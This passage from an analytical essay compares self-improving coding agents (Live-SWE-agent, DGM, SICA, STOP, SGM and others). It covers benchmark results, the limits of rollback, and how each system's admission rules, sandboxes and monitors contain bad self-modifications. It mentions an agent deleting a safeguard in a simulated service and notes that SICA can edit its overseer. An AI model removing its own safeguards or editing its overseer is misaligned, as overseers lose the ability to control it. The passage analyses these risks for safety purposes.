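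On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent beat mini-SWE-agent with each of four models, by 3.2 to 4.8 points. One gain of that size could be luck, but four in the same direction probably aren't. On a random subset of 50 tasks, the effect depended heavily on the model:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% |
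| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% |

GPT-5 Nano solved 22 tasks with the shell alone and 7 when it could make tools. Xia and colleagues found that the model didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. Even a greedy comparison of the two setups would have switched tool-making off for this model, but the agent doesn't compare them.

Xia and colleagues discard the modified agent after each task and cap each task at 250 steps and $3, so a bad tool can ruin only one attempt on the benchmark. In real use, the tool would run on somebody's files, and whoever reviewed the agent's work would have to notice any damage.

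Xia and colleagues hope that later versions will save useful tools and load them for future tasks. Saving tools would remove the main limit on a bad tool's influence, so the agent would need a rule for which tools to save. Testing each tool once might not be enough, since earlier work on saved skills found that a procedure harmless in one task can cause harm in another.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

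Developers who tolerate bad changes usually count on being able to restore an earlier version. Some tools can also undo part of a run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Shepherd, a programming environment in which a developer can roll back, fork, modify and resume an agent's recorded execution. The developer can return to the step before a mistake instead of restarting the task.

Restoring an earlier version doesn't recover the resources the search has used. Wu and colleagues make this point about checkpoints, and add that a system may lose opportunities it would have met on a different path. The cost can be large if nobody notices an error for a long time. Suppose a fault had entered the DGM in round 4 and spread to every useful later agent, and the developers had found it only at the end. Rerunning rounds 5 to 80, at an average of $275 each, would cost about $20,900, nearly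 as much as the whole original run.

Later changes may also depend on the faulty one. In the invented example from the start, version C solves 30% of tasks because it uses the file-editing tool that version B introduced. If that tool turned out to corrupt certain files, returning to version A would remove the fault but also put the agent back at 20%. The developer could instead repair the tool in C, but would then have to retest the agent. Many later improvements in the DGM's archive similarly build on node 24's editing command.

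A bad idea can also keep influencing the search after the version that introduced it is rejected. Each SICA agent that makes an edit reads the archive of earlier attempts, and Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas often led to variations on the same theme, such as ways to cache open files. When those early ideas were poor, later suggestions were often worse too. Deleting a failed version from the archive might end the fixation, but it would also remove an example that could show the agent what not to do, so the agent might try the same idea again.

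Rollback can't reverse what the agent did outside its own code. In the simulated operations service described earlier, restoring a deleted safeguard would not bring back an entry the agent had removed while the safeguard was missing. The DGM's sandbox and limited network access largely prevent such actions during the search, so its rollback is more complete than it would be for an agent with access to customers' data.

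To undo a bad change, a developer also has to notice it. If a change removes one of several overlapping safeguards, it may cause no visible harm until another safeguard fails. By then, many later edits may depend on the version without the first one.

### Each system as a risk policy

The table presents each system's design as a set of decisions about risk. STOP is the Self-Taught Optimizer, and SGM is the Statistical Gödel Machine.

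| System | What admission requires | What promotion requires | Error it tolerates | What limits the harm | Can the agent edit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The best score among the new rewrites | Nothing more; STOP returns the last improver | A new version that is worse than the old one | Fixed number of rounds, sandbox, limits on model calls | Partly |
| SICA | Nothing | Nothing more; SICA returns the last agent | Weak agents in the archive | Overseer, time and cost limits, best agent makes each edit | Unclear; it can edit the overseer |
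| DGM | The agent compiles and can still edit code | The top score, for reporting only | Weak or lucky agents in the archive | Sandbox, time limits, monitoring, no deployment | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Good enough results in staged tests; details vary | Verification for the chip circuit; no published standard for all uses | Loss of good candidates in early tests | Evaluator outside the editable code; only chosen programs leave the search | No |
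| SGM | A statistical test within the run's error budget | The same test | Missed improvements | Error budget, protected verification layer | No |
| Live-SWE-agent | The model's decision to write a tool | Nothing; no tool outlasts its task | Useless or harmful tools during a task | 250 steps, $3, discarded tools | It has no separate rule |

SGM is the only one of these systems that requires strong evidence before each change. Like SGM, STOP replaces the old version immediately, but it requires much less evidence, so it relies on the limits placed on the run.

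### Safety or search efficiency

The developers mostly explain the choices in the table in terms of search rather than risk. Zhang and colleagues keep an archive to escape local optima and test in stages to save money. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents a later system in the same family, describes earlier systems as mainly deciding which agent in the archive to expand. That decision determines how the system uses its next round, so making it well saves money but doesn't make any agent safer.

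Zhang and colleagues discuss safety at length, but the safeguards they describe (the sandbox, time limits, monitoring, narrow scope and the decision not to deploy) don't affect which working agents the archive admits. A developer who copied only the DGM's admission rule into a live product would let in bad changes without the safeguards that contain them.

Some measures serve both practical and safety purposes. Robeyns and colleagues introduce the overseer as a way to keep long runs on task and out of loops, and later present it as a safety measure. Other limits are for convenience. Xia and colleagues took their caps of 250 steps and $3 from mini-SWE-agent's default settings. They also discard tools, but would like to stop doing so.

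Wu and colleagues are the clearest exception. They limit false acceptances because rollback can't recover some losses. They also state that SGM doesn't improve the search algorithm by itself. A developer who only wants to find a high-scoring agent quickly would have little reason to run SGM's tests.

The reason for a limit also affects how long it is likely to last. Zhang and colleagues keep the DGM's archive rule and parent selection fixed because their computing budget is limited. They estimate that if agents could change these parts, finding the same improvements could take exponentially more computation. Hyperagents cites safety as well as computation for a similar limit. Cheaper computing would weaken the computing reason but not the safety reason, because a larger search also gives agents more chances to find changes that corrupt the process.
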